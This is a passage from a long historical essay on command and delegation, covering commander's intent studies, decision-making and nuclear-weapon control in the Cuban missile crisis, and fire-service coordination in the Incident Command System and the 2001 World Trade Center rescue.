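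The 34% figure is uncertain. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, 11 matches would fit a true rate anywhere from about 20% to about 50%. They were not independent, because each company commander appears twice and only four battalion commanders set the standard. The experiment also had no comparison group that received detailed orders, or orders with no statement of intent, so it cannot show whether the intent statements helped.

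The exercise also measured agreement rather than success, and a company commander on the spot might do better by choosing something different from his superior. Intent leaves the method open, so it is debatable whether the three substantially different actions that the battalion commanders accepted should count as failures. The battalion commanders said the company commanders were thinking along the right lines. If those three count as matches and the three lucky ones do not, the result is 14 out of 32, or 44%. Even that is a poor score for officers who had two weeks to prepare and faced no enemy fire or broken radios. All four battalion commanders found the exercise worthwhile, and the results showed them clearly how well they had communicated their intent.

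Company commanders who had worked longer for their battalion commanders showed no visible advantage, though sixteen people are too few to rule one out. Their time together ranged from one week to 21 months.

Shattuck and Woods blame part of the result on intent statements that described a method instead of a goal. American commanders learned to state a purpose, a method and an end state, and the method sections were often very specific. Such a statement doesn't help when an unforeseen obstacle rules out the method. Shattuck and Woods advise superiors to describe the limits of acceptable solutions, let subordinates act freely within them, and check their understanding by asking what they would do in imagined situations. They also want a commander to impart "presence", meaning that subordinates know his goals, constraints and priorities well enough to decide as he would if he were there.

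Battalions can train for this with the experiment's method. The commander and his subordinates each record how they would respond to an invented surprise, then watch the recordings together and discuss the differences. Army schools at the time made officers practise writing intent statements, but gave them almost no practice in interpreting someone else's when the plan had failed.

### What armies write and what they do

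The US Army's 1982 field manual, which drew on the German example, made intent a named part of orders. The 1993 edition required the statement of intent to be concise and clear to commanders two levels down, so that it would still be understood after at least one commander had passed it on. The Army's 2019 manual on mission command lists seven principles: competence (added in that edition), mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and the acceptance of risk.

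*Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposes the most ambitious modern version of the idea. It judges command systems against an ideal in which a commander's vision of a battle is so sound, and his subordinates understand it so well, that he could leave before the fighting starts. It concludes that the most important thing to send up the chain during a battle is news that the commander's idea is wrong. The six battles used to test the theory were chosen to illustrate it, and two of them fit awkwardly. Heinz Guderian, whose German corps crossed the Meuse at Sedan in 1940, and Harold Moore, who led an American battalion at Ia Drang in Vietnam in 1965, had no clearly expressed concept and relied on doctrine and training instead. A clearly expressed concept can also be unsound, as Field Marshal Montgomery's was at Arnhem in 1944,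 and the clarity then only helps more people to carry out a bad idea.

Real statements of intent often fall short of the manual. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them from American officers, ranging from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander at the Army's desert training centre in California wrote a long one that told each unit what to do and where. He gave a better statement of intent when a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, and he replied impatiently that if it went wrong another task force would not get through.

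Even the German army of the Second World War, the usual model for mission command, seems to have used it less than its admirers suppose. The historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions and found that independent action was the exception in the lower ranks. Superiors could supervise closely because they had better radios and generals led from near the front. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at about 5%. In the higher ranks, Sigg found more generals who exceeded their orders, but partly out of ambition and rivalry.

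*We Preach Subordinate Empowerment, So Why Don't We Practice It?* (Burke, 2016), an opinion piece by the American military writer Crispin Burke, describes the same gap in today's US Army. Burke reports that officers praise mission command in public and complain about micromanagement in private. He gives three causes. Communications technology tempts superiors to interfere and encourages subordinates to ask for instructions. Senior officers have taken back many decisions for the sake of safety, so a mission may now need approval from a battalion commander who could have approved it as a lieutenant 20 years earlier. And the Army punishes mistakes more than it used to, partly because news of them travels so fast.

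Burke offers examples rather than measurements. His claim that every advance in communications brings more central control is too strong, since the telephone did not give Rawlinson control of the Somme. Burke's point about incentives is more convincing. A superior who must answer for his subordinates' bad decisions has a reason to take those decisions back whenever his equipment allows it. In Moltke's time, a commander could rarely do so once the fighting had begun. By the Second World War, company commanders had radios, and according to Burke many of them went out on patrol with their platoons just to escape their superiors' constant demands.

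## The Cuban missile crisis: controlling single ships from Washington

In October 1962 the President of the United States could get an order to a single distant ship within minutes, which neither Moltke nor Haig could do. On the 14th an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the Executive Committee or ExComm, to decide how to respond. On the 22nd he announced on television that the US Navy would stop shipments of offensive weapons to the island. He called this a quarantine because a blockade was legally an act of war. The crisis eased on the 28th, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to dismantle the missiles.

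Kennedy wanted to control military moves closely. He had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe's leaders lost control of events in 1914, and had suggested his military chiefs read it. The failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 had made him more determined to examine plans himself. He also had the equipment for close control. *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) describes the White House Situation Room, set up in 1961 with secure telephones, teletype and voice radio, where the President had complete and timely information on every Navy unit in the quarantine.

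### What the White House controlled

Kennedy and his advisers decided what the quarantine covered (weapons at first, with fuel reserved for a later step), when it began and how long the Navy should wait before boarding anyone. They also chose which ships to board. On 25 October the Navy hailed a Soviet tanker, the *Bucharest*, and let it sail on. The next morning sailors boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, which was less provocative than boarding a Soviet ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *25 years after blink* (1987), the President made every boarding decision himself.

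The quarantine was unusually well suited to direct control. Only a few ships were approaching at any time, and a merchant ship travelling at 10 to 20 knots took hours or days to reach the line. The choice for each ship was simple (stop it, board it or let it pass) and could wait until ExComm met. ExComm could spend an hour on one ship, whereas a commander of 10,000 soldiers could not give each soldier that much attention.

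Even so, the arrangement was awkward. An order from Kennedy went through Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense; General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy; and Admiral Robert Dennison, the commander in the Atlantic. Bouchard points out that this chain was meant for commanders who received an objective and worked out the rest themselves. When Washington stations came on the radio, they jammed Dennison's circuits and he had to tell them to get off. Close control also took up senior leaders' attention. Bouchard found that ExComm examined military options in great detail but rarely planned beyond the next step.

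On 24 October, the day the quarantine took effect, ExComm believed that two Soviet ships, the *Kimovsk* and the *Yuri Gagarin*, were within a few miles of the line. When news arrived that Soviet ships were turning back, Secretary of State Dean Rusk remarked that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other fellow had just blinked. By then the two ships were more than 500 nautical miles from the line and on their way home. Early on the 23rd, Khrushchev had ordered 16 missile-carrying ships to turn round. Writers repeated Rusk's story for more than 40 years. Michael Dobbs plotted the ships' positions from American and Soviet records, and his *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) shows that there was no such confrontation.

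A Navy captain later said the ships had turned back at 3 a.m. Washington time on the 23rd. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, picked up signs of this during the following night but found them inconclusive. It told the Navy's command centre at 10.40 a.m. on the 24th. Kennedy immediately ordered the aircraft carrier *Essex* not to engage the ships, and the Navy reached it by radio between 10.45 and 11. The order took at most 20 minutes to reach the *Essex*, but news of the turn had taken almost 32 hours to reach the command centre. Better radio had made sending orders faster but left observation nearly as slow as before. Some of the information was still wrong that afternoon, when the CIA director dictated a note about an attempt to intercept the *Kimovsk*.

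Khrushchev could control his merchant ships better than Kennedy could track them. He ordered most of the ships carrying missiles to turn back but let five ships that were already close to Cuba continue, including one loaded with nuclear warheads. He had much less control over the four submarines he kept near the quarantine line.

### Depth charges as signals

The four submarines had left Kola Bay, in the Arctic, on 1 October. Nobody on the American side knew that each carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On 23 October, McNamara instructed the Navy to signal submarines to surface and identify themselves (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The signals were practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. When McNamara explained this to ExComm the next morning, Kennedy put his hand to his face and closed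 his fist, according to his brother Robert.

McNamara's instruction set a procedure, so the destroyers did not need a new order for each submarine. The procedure depended on the submarine crews knowing what the explosions meant. The State Department sent it to Moscow on the 24th, but Dobbs found that nobody passed it on to the crews.

On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice charges around one of the submarines, B-59, under Captain Valentin Savitsky. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be on board. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a 1997 speech, he recalled temperatures of 50°C, bad air and sailors fainting at their posts. Contact with Moscow was unreliable, and the crews followed the crisis through scraps of American public radio. Their instructions allowed them to use conventional weapons if the commander-in-chief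 of the Navy ordered it or if they were attacked. No order came, so Savitsky had to judge for himself whether the practice charges were an attack.

Accounts of what Savitsky did conflict. Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept group on B-59, told his version to a Russian journalist, and it appeared in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's account, Savitsky loses his temper while the submarine is still under water, has the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouts that they will sink the Americans and die doing it. He then calms down, consults Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

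Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in a 2012 interview that the outburst came later, after B-59 had surfaced that night. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports his version. In his account, American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights and fired their guns. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

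Arkhipov's speech is the only account by someone who was on the tower, and it is evasive. He never describes a nuclear order or any part he played in stopping one. He says the searchlights blinded the captain, who could not have given any order until he could see that the gunfire was passing alongside. But he also says that if a captain had instinctively dived, nobody on board would then have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or past them. Arkhipov was angry that the story had become public, which gave him a reason to leave things out.

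Popular retellings simplify the scene by adding a launch rule. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a newspaper report on the documents released in 2002, Arkhipov tells Savitsky that he may fire only if the hull has been breached. According to The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, two officers could normally have approved a launch, and Arkhipov had a say only because he was on board. In Orlov's and Ketov's versions, which do not depend on either rule, Arkhipov persuades, or helps persuade, a frightened Savitsky. The evidence does not settle whether Savitsky called for the torpedo, or when. In all the versions, people on the submarine made the decision, and neither government took part.

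Neither government learned of the incident for a long time. The draft report that the submarine commanders prepared for Moscow that winter did not mention it, and a newspaper first published the story in 1995. Kennedy, who had worried about this kind of encounter, died in 1963 without learning how close it may have come.

### A U-2 over the Soviet Union

On the same day, a U-2 on a mission unrelated to Cuba crossed into Soviet airspace. Throughout the crisis, the US Air Force kept sending planes to the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Captain Charles Maultsby took off from Alaska at 4 a.m. Washington time. The northern lights kept him from navigating accurately by the stars, and around noon, when he should have been landing, he flew over the Chukotka Peninsula in the far east of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down but could not. The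 Americans sent up two fighters armed with nuclear warheads.

According to the National Security Archive (2008), the Strategic Air Command, which ran the mission, could follow both Maultsby and his pursuers by listening to Soviet air defence communications. It could not tell him what it knew, because its ability to listen in was secret. Navigators instead told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. His own commander did not know he had gone to the Pole until headquarters telephoned to ask what one of his planes was doing over Russia.

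McNamara heard the news at 1.41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after Maultsby had entered Soviet airspace, and telephoned Kennedy four minutes later. By then Maultsby had left Soviet airspace and was gliding towards Alaska, out of fuel. Most of the delay occurred below McNamara, in the Air Force, which knew about the problem and did not report it.

Nobody in the White House had decided to send this flight or thought of stopping it. Once McNamara knew, he recalled a second U-2 already on its way to the Pole and cancelled the rest of the sampling missions. These vetoes worked, but they came too late to prevent the dangerous flight. Khrushchev told Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the intruder for a nuclear bomber.

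### A U-2 over Cuba

While Maultsby was on his way back from the Pole, Soviet troops in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had not made the decision. The National Security Archive (2008) quotes General Leonid Garbuz, deputy commander of the Soviet forces on the island, who was in the command centre with General Stepan Grechko, the head of air defence. Soviet troops had just moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo, and Anderson flew over them. The two generals feared that his flight would reveal the missiles to the Americans.

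Grechko tried several times to reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev, but could not find him. There was no time to get an answer from Moscow. Pliyev had asked the defence minister more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes but had received no reply. After thinking for a moment, Grechko said they should take responsibility themselves. The order went to a regional headquarters at Camagüey and from there to a missile site near Banes.

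The Americans had some warning of this. A ship off Havana had detected Soviet air defence radar switching on shortly after midnight. The Strategic Air Command cancelled three other flights but let Anderson go. Another American aircraft then picked up the radar that guides missiles to their target. Its crew could report this to Washington but had no way to warn Anderson.

The missiles hit at 11.19 a.m. Washington time, according to JFK+50's *Black Saturday, October 27, 1962* (2012), a blog that retells the period day by day. McNamara told Kennedy that afternoon during an ExComm meeting. Kennedy could control the next decision, and he put off air strikes on the Soviet missile sites until Khrushchev had had time to answer his latest proposals.

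Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev were each losing control of their forces in the field but believed that the other still had full control, so they mistook local acts for orders from the top. On this argument, that belief was dangerous even when a leader's own orders were careful. If Kennedy had assumed that Khrushchev chose to kill Anderson, retaliation would have looked much more reasonable.

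### Allison's organisational routines

The political scientist Graham Allison made the crisis a standard example of leaders' limited control over their governments, first in a 1969 article and then in *Essence of Decision* (1971). In his organisational model, a government is a loose collection of organisations, each with a limited set of rehearsed routines. Organisations need these routines to coordinate hundreds of people, and cannot improvise new ones overnight. Leaders can choose which routine to start and can alter some of its details, but the organisation's earlier training determines most of what happens.

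The routines also determine what leaders know and what they think they can do. Officials decided on 4 October to fly over western Cuba, where they suspected missiles, but the flight did not take place for ten days, largely because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing over whose pilots should fly it. When Kennedy asked about a small air strike on the missiles alone, the Air Force offered a bombardment of at least 500 sorties, partly because it classed the missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving them would take six days.

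The usual account was that Kennedy had ordered the Navy to move the quarantine line closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time, and that the Navy had obeyed under protest. Allison calculated from the place where the *Marucla* was boarded that the destroyers had stayed on their original arc, 500 miles out, and suspected that the Navy had quietly resisted. But Bouchard describes Kennedy's order of 23 October as an instruction to delay the first boardings. If that was all he ordered, the Navy could have obeyed him and still left the destroyers where they were.

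Allison's best-known scene is a quarrel in the Navy's command centre. McNamara wanted to know who would make the first interception, whether there were Russian speakers on board, and what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions. Admiral Anderson waved the manual of Navy regulations at him and said it was all in there. He then suggested that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. The dialogue comes from participants' recollections, so the wording is uncertain. Allison places the quarrel after the news that the Soviet ships had stopped. By Dobbs's chronology, the missile ships had been heading home for more than a day by then, so nothing the two men said could have affected them. The quarrel still shows two ideas of control. Anderson had a protocol for stopping ships, and McNamara feared that following it correctly would start a war.

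Allison's model fits some of the crisis well. Maultsby's flight is a better example than the ones Allison relied on, because a routine continued while everyone at the top was looking at Cuba. The model fits the shooting down of Anderson less well. Soviet air defence existed to shoot down planes, but two generals discussed that morning whether to do it, and they knew they lacked permission. Routine explains even less of what happened on B-59, which depended on one man's nerves and another man's judgement. McNamara himself ordered the depth-charge procedure in the middle of the crisis, so leaders could sometimes shape a routine as well as trigger one.

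Other scholars criticised the theory itself. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of Allison's three models and concluded that all of them needed substantial reformulation. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein argued that the 1999 edition, which Allison wrote with Philip Zelikow, neither explained the crisis nor repaired the faults of the first edition. Allison's narrower point, that leaders choose from what their organisations can already do, has held up better than his account of the Navy.

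The U.S. Naval Institute complained in 1987 that many people in Washington had taken the quarantine as proof that the capital should control naval operations in every case, and that commanders at sea had lost authority as a result. The quarantine's success was weak evidence for that conclusion, because the most dangerous ships had turned round before it began.

### Locks and the always/never dilemma

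The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem with nuclear weapons the always/never dilemma. States need the weapons "to always be useable when they want them to be" (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020), and never otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. If commanders can fire only with a code from the capital, an enemy who destroys the capital may leave them unable to fire. Letting them fire without a code means a frightened or disobedient commander can start a war.

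A permissive action link is a coded lock that serves the "never" side by preventing anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The crew has the weapon, but a higher authority holds the code and releases it only with an order to use the weapon. Kennedy had ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962, four months before the crisis.

An ordinary veto has to arrive in time, and hardly any message did on 27 October. The lock blocks action in advance, so it works even if the superior is asleep or has not noticed the danger. It also works equally well whether the subordinate is one level down or six.

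A lock on B-59's nuclear torpedo would have stopped Savitsky from firing it, but he still would not have known that the explosions were signals, and he could still have refused to surface or fired an ordinary torpedo at a destroyer. If war had begun, the lock would also have blocked a shot that Moscow wanted, because the submarine could barely receive a message, let alone an unlock code.

People can also serve as a lock. On B-130, another of the four submarines, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but the officer guarding it told him they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. According to Burr and Blanton, Shumkov later said he had never meant to use the torpedo and only wanted to impress the political officer. Many states require two or more people to agree at various points in the chain of command, according to War on the Rocks' *When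 the world's at stake*. Such a rule is more flexible than a code, but two people in the same hot submarine may reach the same wrong conclusion.

States that worry more about always being able to use their nuclear weapons delegate the authority to fire them. President Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, authorised some nuclear use in advance. According to a chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, this meant approving military action without knowing exactly when or how it would happen. Some states keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it as a crisis grows. That makes a surprise attack less likely to disarm them, but it gives local commanders the power to fire when they are most tired and most likely to misread what they see.

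For ordinary operations, the US Navy developed command by negation, which is almost the reverse of a lock. A subordinate reports what he intends to do and then does it unless his superior objects. The message is often marked UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed". The practice spread through the fleet in the 1980s, when airborne radar, underwater listening systems and satellites were sending a force's commander more information than one person could act on. Better communication therefore led to more delegation within the fleet, even as Washington was tempted to use it to take decisions away from the fleet. Like mission command, the practice relies on subordinates who understand what their superior wants, but it keeps the superior informed and able to step in.

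A subordinate who hears nothing from his superior cannot act if the weapon is locked, but he can under command by negation. This is faster, but it also means that an action goes ahead when the radio has failed or the superior is busy with something else. The rule is reasonable for a captain chasing a contact but terrible for one with a nuclear torpedo. In Cuba, Pliyev had asked Moscow for permission to fire and received no reply. He was supposed to wait for one, but on 27 October his deputies took the silence to mean that they could decide for themselves.

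## Fire services: common procedures and the World Trade Center response

Kennedy's order to the *Essex* passed through a single chain of command whose members shared a radio system and a vocabulary. A large wildfire brings together crews from many separate agencies, and in California in 1970 those agencies had no common radio system or vocabulary. Over 13 days that year, fires killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, all the agencies cooperated as well as they could, but problems with communication and coordination hampered them. The next year, Congress approved money for the US Forest Service to design a better system. FIRESCOPE, a partnership of local, state and federal agencies, did the work.

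According to the U.S. Forest Service, too many people reported to one supervisor, and agencies organised themselves differently, used different terms and had incompatible radios. They hardly planned together, and often nobody could tell who had authority over whom. The worst problem, in the Forest Service's view, was probably that objectives were unclear or missing. The Northwest Fire Science Consortium adds that the agencies had no common standards for qualifications, which made it harder to know what a visiting crew could do.

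Giving more orders would not have helped much, because agencies could misunderstand them. In American fire services a "tanker" can be a water truck or an aircraft, so a commander who asked another agency for one might have got the wrong thing. The FIRESCOPE partners therefore agreed on common procedures before the next big fire. They spent several years designing and field-testing these procedures, called the Incident Command System. They also agreed on who would use which radio frequencies and set up a centre to coordinate agencies across the region. FIRESCOPE first tested the whole system in 1982, in an exercise that simulated several major fires burning in southern California at once.

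### How the system works

The system standardises how an emergency response is organised and leaves much of the firefighting to the people doing it. *NIMS Management Characteristic*, course material from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes the system's parts. NIMS is the National Incident Management System, the national framework that now includes the Incident Command System. Everyone uses the same names for jobs, equipment and places, so a crew from another county knows what a "staging area" is and what a "section chief" does.

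An incident commander sets objectives for a fixed operational period. The plan for that period records the objectives, the tactics and each unit's assignment. A small incident may need only a spoken plan, but a written one matters more when the work runs into a second period or involves several agencies. At the end of the period, the commander compares the results with the objectives and sets new objectives. This control loop is slower than one in which a superior picks each action, and one commander can run it for a very large force.

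The work falls into fixed functions: command, operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration, with intelligence sometimes added. Under FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006), a commander fills only the posts the incident needs, and the next level up does the work of any post left empty. Suppose a captain and one crew reach a grass fire. The captain commands, plans and orders supplies. If seven more crews arrive, the captain can appoint two supervisors with four crews each. If the fire burns for days, section chiefs take over planning and supplies, and their posts end when the fire dies down.

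The recommended span of control is five, close to what Hamilton suggested from experience. FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives a range of three to seven but calls the figure a guideline and tells supervisors to use their judgement. Distance, danger and the type of task can change the workable number. A supervisor with too many subordinates appoints others to direct some of them, or moves some to another part of the organisation.

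Each person reports to only one supervisor, and every unit checks in when it arrives and checks out when it leaves. Units are supposed to stay away unless someone in authority requests them, because a commander cannot keep track of people who simply turn up. When one commander replaces another, the outgoing commander briefs the new one on everything essential, and someone tells the whole force about the change. If several agencies have authority over the same incident, their leaders can form a unified command and set objectives together, while each agency keeps its own authority.

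With these procedures, a crew leader knows whom to ask, what the others are trying to do and which channel to use, but not where to point a hose. Nobody could settle the first three questions during the fires of 1970.

### The North Tower lobby

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew an airliner into the North Tower of the World Trade Center in New York at 8.46 a.m., and a second into the South Tower at 9.03. *Heroism and Horror*, chapter 9 of the national 9/11 Commission's report, reconstructs the rescue operation in detail. New York's fire department began to respond within five seconds of the first crash. It worked in companies, normally of one officer and four or five firefighters. Engine companies mainly put out fires, and ladder companies mainly rescued people.

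A battalion chief reached the North Tower lobby at about 8.52 with four companies and took command because he was the highest-ranking officer there. Minutes later the division chief for Lower Manhattan took over from him. At about nine o'clock the Chief of Department, who headed all the department's operations, took overall command from the street outside. The chiefs in the lobbies still made the tactical decisions. The senior chief in the North Tower spoke to the Chief of Department only twice, both times briefly.

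At about 8.57 the lobby chiefs sent one engine company and one ladder company up a stairway to scout. The others lined up and waited, as the department's procedure for tall buildings required. A chief who was there recalls in Fire Engineering's *North Tower Command* that no company went past the lobby without an assignment. By the time the scouts went up, the chiefs had decided that everyone should leave both towers. They had also decided only to rescue people, because several floors of about an acre each were burning, more than they could put out.

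They made these decisions with very little information. They did not know which floors the plane had hit, whether any stairway led through the damage or whether the upper floors had water, and they could not see the fire from outside. One of them told the 9/11 Commission that "people watching on TV certainly had more knowledge" of the upper floors. After the second crash they sent many companies up with instructions only to climb towards the damage and report by radio, and sent others to rescue particular groups trapped in lifts or offices. A company's officer therefore made many of the choices on the way up, such as which floors to search and when to rest men carrying about 100 pounds of equipment.

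The chiefs tried to track the companies on a magnetic board, but too many arrived. By 9.15 far more firefighters were at the scene or on their way than the commanders had requested. Dispatchers had sent extra companies, and others had set out without being dispatched. The attack also came near the nine o'clock change of shift, so officers let men who were going off duty ride along. Other off-duty firefighters came from home, and some set out separately from their firehouses against explicit instructions.

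Meanwhile, the South Tower had too few companies. Some could not find its staging area or went to the wrong tower, and about 14 ended up in the hotel next to the towers. A chief there tried to send some of these to the South Tower but mistakenly directed them to the North Tower. The chief in Fire Engineering's account remembers no South Tower companies reporting to him and no surplus in the North Tower. He may be right about his own lobby, since the Commission found that several companies entered the North Tower through the hotel.

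### One button and a crowded channel

After a bomb attack on the towers in 1993, firefighters found that their radio signals often could not get through the many floors of steel and concrete. The Port Authority, the public body that owned the towers, installed a repeater, a device that picks up weak signals and rebroadcasts them more strongly. The fire department asked for it to be kept off when it wasn't needed, because it could interfere with operations elsewhere. By 2001 the controls were in the tower lobbies, and the fire department was solely responsible for switching it on.

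The North Tower's console had one button that let portable radios use the repeater and another that let the handset on the desk transmit. Someone pressed the first at 8.54, but nobody pressed the second, so the chief with the handset could not transmit when the chiefs tested the system at 9.05. He apparently could not hear a colleague's portable radio either, perhaps because the volume was down. The chiefs understandably concluded that the repeater was broken and did without it.

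The repeater was in fact working, at least for portable radios. The senior chief in the South Tower lobby used it to talk to a battalion chief who was climbing the stairs, and for the first 15 minutes they communicated well. A security official told a ladder company that the damage began at the 78th floor, and the company passed this on. The battalion chief then sent another company to look for a lift that went that high. But no chief outside the South Tower realised that anyone was using the channel, so at first the lobby chief could not tell the others how badly he needed more companies. At about 9.21 he stopped using the channel, and the battalion chief lost contact with him. The battalion chief continued to direct the rescue on the upper floors and reached the 78th floor just before the tower fell.

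In the North Tower, companies followed procedure and stayed on a radio channel called tactical 1, since nobody told them otherwise. The channel suited an ordinary fire, where only a few companies and their chief need to hear each other. With dozens of companies on it, people talked over one another and much of the traffic was unintelligible. Chiefs who called a particular company often got no reply. At 9.32 a senior chief ordered every company in the tower back to the lobby, possibly because of a false report of a third plane. There is no evidence that any returned, and the chiefs carried on once they knew the report was false.

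Reports from the upper floors also got lost or distorted. Callers told emergency operators that about 100 people were trapped on the 105th floor of the North Tower. The news reached the fire department's communications van outside but not the chiefs in the lobby. In the South Tower, a caller on the 106th floor reported at 9.37 that a floor in the nineties was collapsing. Fifteen minutes later, a police dispatcher told officers that the 106th floor was crumbling. The message had changed as people passed it on, like the owl in Bartlett's experiment.

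### What the helicopters saw

Police helicopters had a much better view than the fire chiefs in the lobby. The police sent two at 8.50, and at 8.58 a pilot reported that smoke and flames made it impossible to land on the North Tower's roof. At 9.51 a crew warned of large pieces hanging from the South Tower. The chiefs received no reports from the helicopters. The fire department's main communications van could pick up the police channel, but it was in the garage for repairs, and the backup van couldn't receive that channel. Both departments' procedures called for a firefighter aboard a police helicopter if the crew was going to attempt a rooftop rescue, but no firefighter went aboard that morning.

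The Commission warned against making too much of this, because no pilot predicted that either tower would fall before one did. Even so, a view from outside the buildings could have helped the chiefs decide how high to send people.

The police and fire departments had no shared picture of the rescue either. A directive that Mayor Giuliani had updated in July 2001 named a lead agency for each kind of emergency, but each department still considered itself autonomous. One police rescue team tried to check in with the fire chiefs in the North Tower lobby and was rebuffed. Another entered on a different level and did not try to check in. In the South Tower, an official from the city's Office of Emergency Management made sure that a police team checked in, and its officers agreed to support the firefighters. The office could have combined the departments' information at its headquarters, but the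 headquarters was in a building next to the towers, and the staff left at about 9.30, before any other agency's representative had arrived.

### Advice that no longer fitted

The decision to empty the towers did not reach the operators who answered the city's emergency calls. Their standard advice for a fire in a tall building was to stay low, stay put and wait for rescue. This is usually good advice because moving thousands of people down stairways is dangerous, and many of the injuries in 1993 had happened during the evacuation. But for the next hour, operators often repeated the advice to callers above and below the damage. A group on the 83rd floor of the North Tower asked repeatedly whether the fire was above or below them. Operators transferred them back and forth and told them to stay where they were, and they apparently died.

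In the South Tower, one stairway was at first passable from above the damage to the ground, and at least four people escaped down it from the 81st floor or higher. Others climbed towards the roof and found the doors locked. Operators could not warn them because nobody had told the operators that a roof rescue was impossible.

The chiefs in the lobby saw at once that the usual advice did not suit this fire, but they had no quick way to tell the operators to stop giving it. The same problem occurred on the Somme, where the artillery kept to its timetable after the infantry had fallen behind.

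Most people who could leave did so without waiting for instructions. Security officials at Morgan Stanley, a financial firm with more than 20 floors of the South Tower, decided to evacuate those floors before the second plane hit, while a public announcement was telling people that the building was safe. Of the 2,052 people who died in the complex and whose workplace the Commission could establish, only 110 worked below the floors that the planes hit. These figures exclude rescuers, safety staff and those on the planes. The owners had improved the stairway lighting since 1993 and held regular fire drills. Most people who could walk down were out in under an hour, compared with more than four hours in 1993.

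### The order to leave

At about 9.57 a paramedic told the Chief of Department that an engineer thought both towers were about to collapse. Until then, none of the chiefs at the scene is known to have believed that a whole tower could come down. The South Tower fell two minutes later.

The South Tower's collapse put all the nearby fire command posts out of action. A fireboat on the Hudson immediately reported the collapse on the dispatch channel, but apparently nobody at the scene heard. A chief who was leaving the North Tower lobby did not know the other tower had fallen, but within a minute he ordered everyone in the North Tower to get out, and other chiefs repeated the order. The department had a protocol for an imminent collapse, which included calling "Mayday" repeatedly. Nobody followed it, and most of the orders did not mention the South Tower's collapse.

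The police communicated the order to leave more effectively. The officer in charge of their rescue teams had seen the South Tower collapse from his command post at Church and Vesey streets, on the edge of the site, and he told his teams about it when he ordered them out. Both teams inside the North Tower heard him clearly, though the one on the 31st floor was so incredulous that it asked him to repeat the news. It helped that he had stronger radios and only a handful of teams, all on the right channel.

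At most 32 fire companies sent by the department were in the North Tower, and at least 24 of them received the instruction to leave, either by radio or from other rescuers. A battalion chief on the 35th floor heard it on the less crowded channel reserved for chiefs, and also heard that the South Tower had collapsed. He repeated the order on tactical 1 and then shouted it through a bullhorn at each stairway, which led many firefighters to start down.

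Others heard the order but did not hurry. Some stopped to help people who could not walk, or waited for colleagues who had fallen behind on the climb. Some sat resting while other companies passed them and reminded them to go. Police officers who told firefighters to leave thought some of them would not take orders from the police, and at least one firefighter later confirmed this. At about 10.24, roughly five companies reached the lobby and stood for more than a minute, unsure what to do because no chief was there. A firefighter who had seen from a window that the South Tower was gone urged them to leave. The North Tower collapsed at 10.28, as they were leaving, and killed some of them.

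The fire department lost 343 members that day. Lawson and Vettori's *Emergency Response Operations*, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's investigation, puts the deaths among emergency responders from all services at about 421, out of 2,749 people killed. The Commission concluded that the technical failure of the firefighters' radios, which many people blamed, contributed to the deaths in the North Tower but was not the main cause. Most companies had received the order to evacuate, and many men died because they stayed to help, tried to regroup or did not realise how urgent it was. Others had gone into the tower without being sent. Some of them had their radios on another channel, and some were off duty and had no radios.

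The Commission's conclusion covers the equipment and does not show that communication hardly mattered. The figure of 24 counts companies, not people, and includes those that heard the order from someone on the stairs. Men on the wrong channel, or on one too crowded to understand, missed the message even if their radios worked. Several survivors thought that they and others would have left faster had they known that the South Tower had fallen, so leaving out the reason for the order probably led to deaths. Still, the reason would not have persuaded everyone. One officer understood the order and knew about the collapse, but his company delayed because he wanted to help people who could not walk.

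### The Pentagon on the same morning

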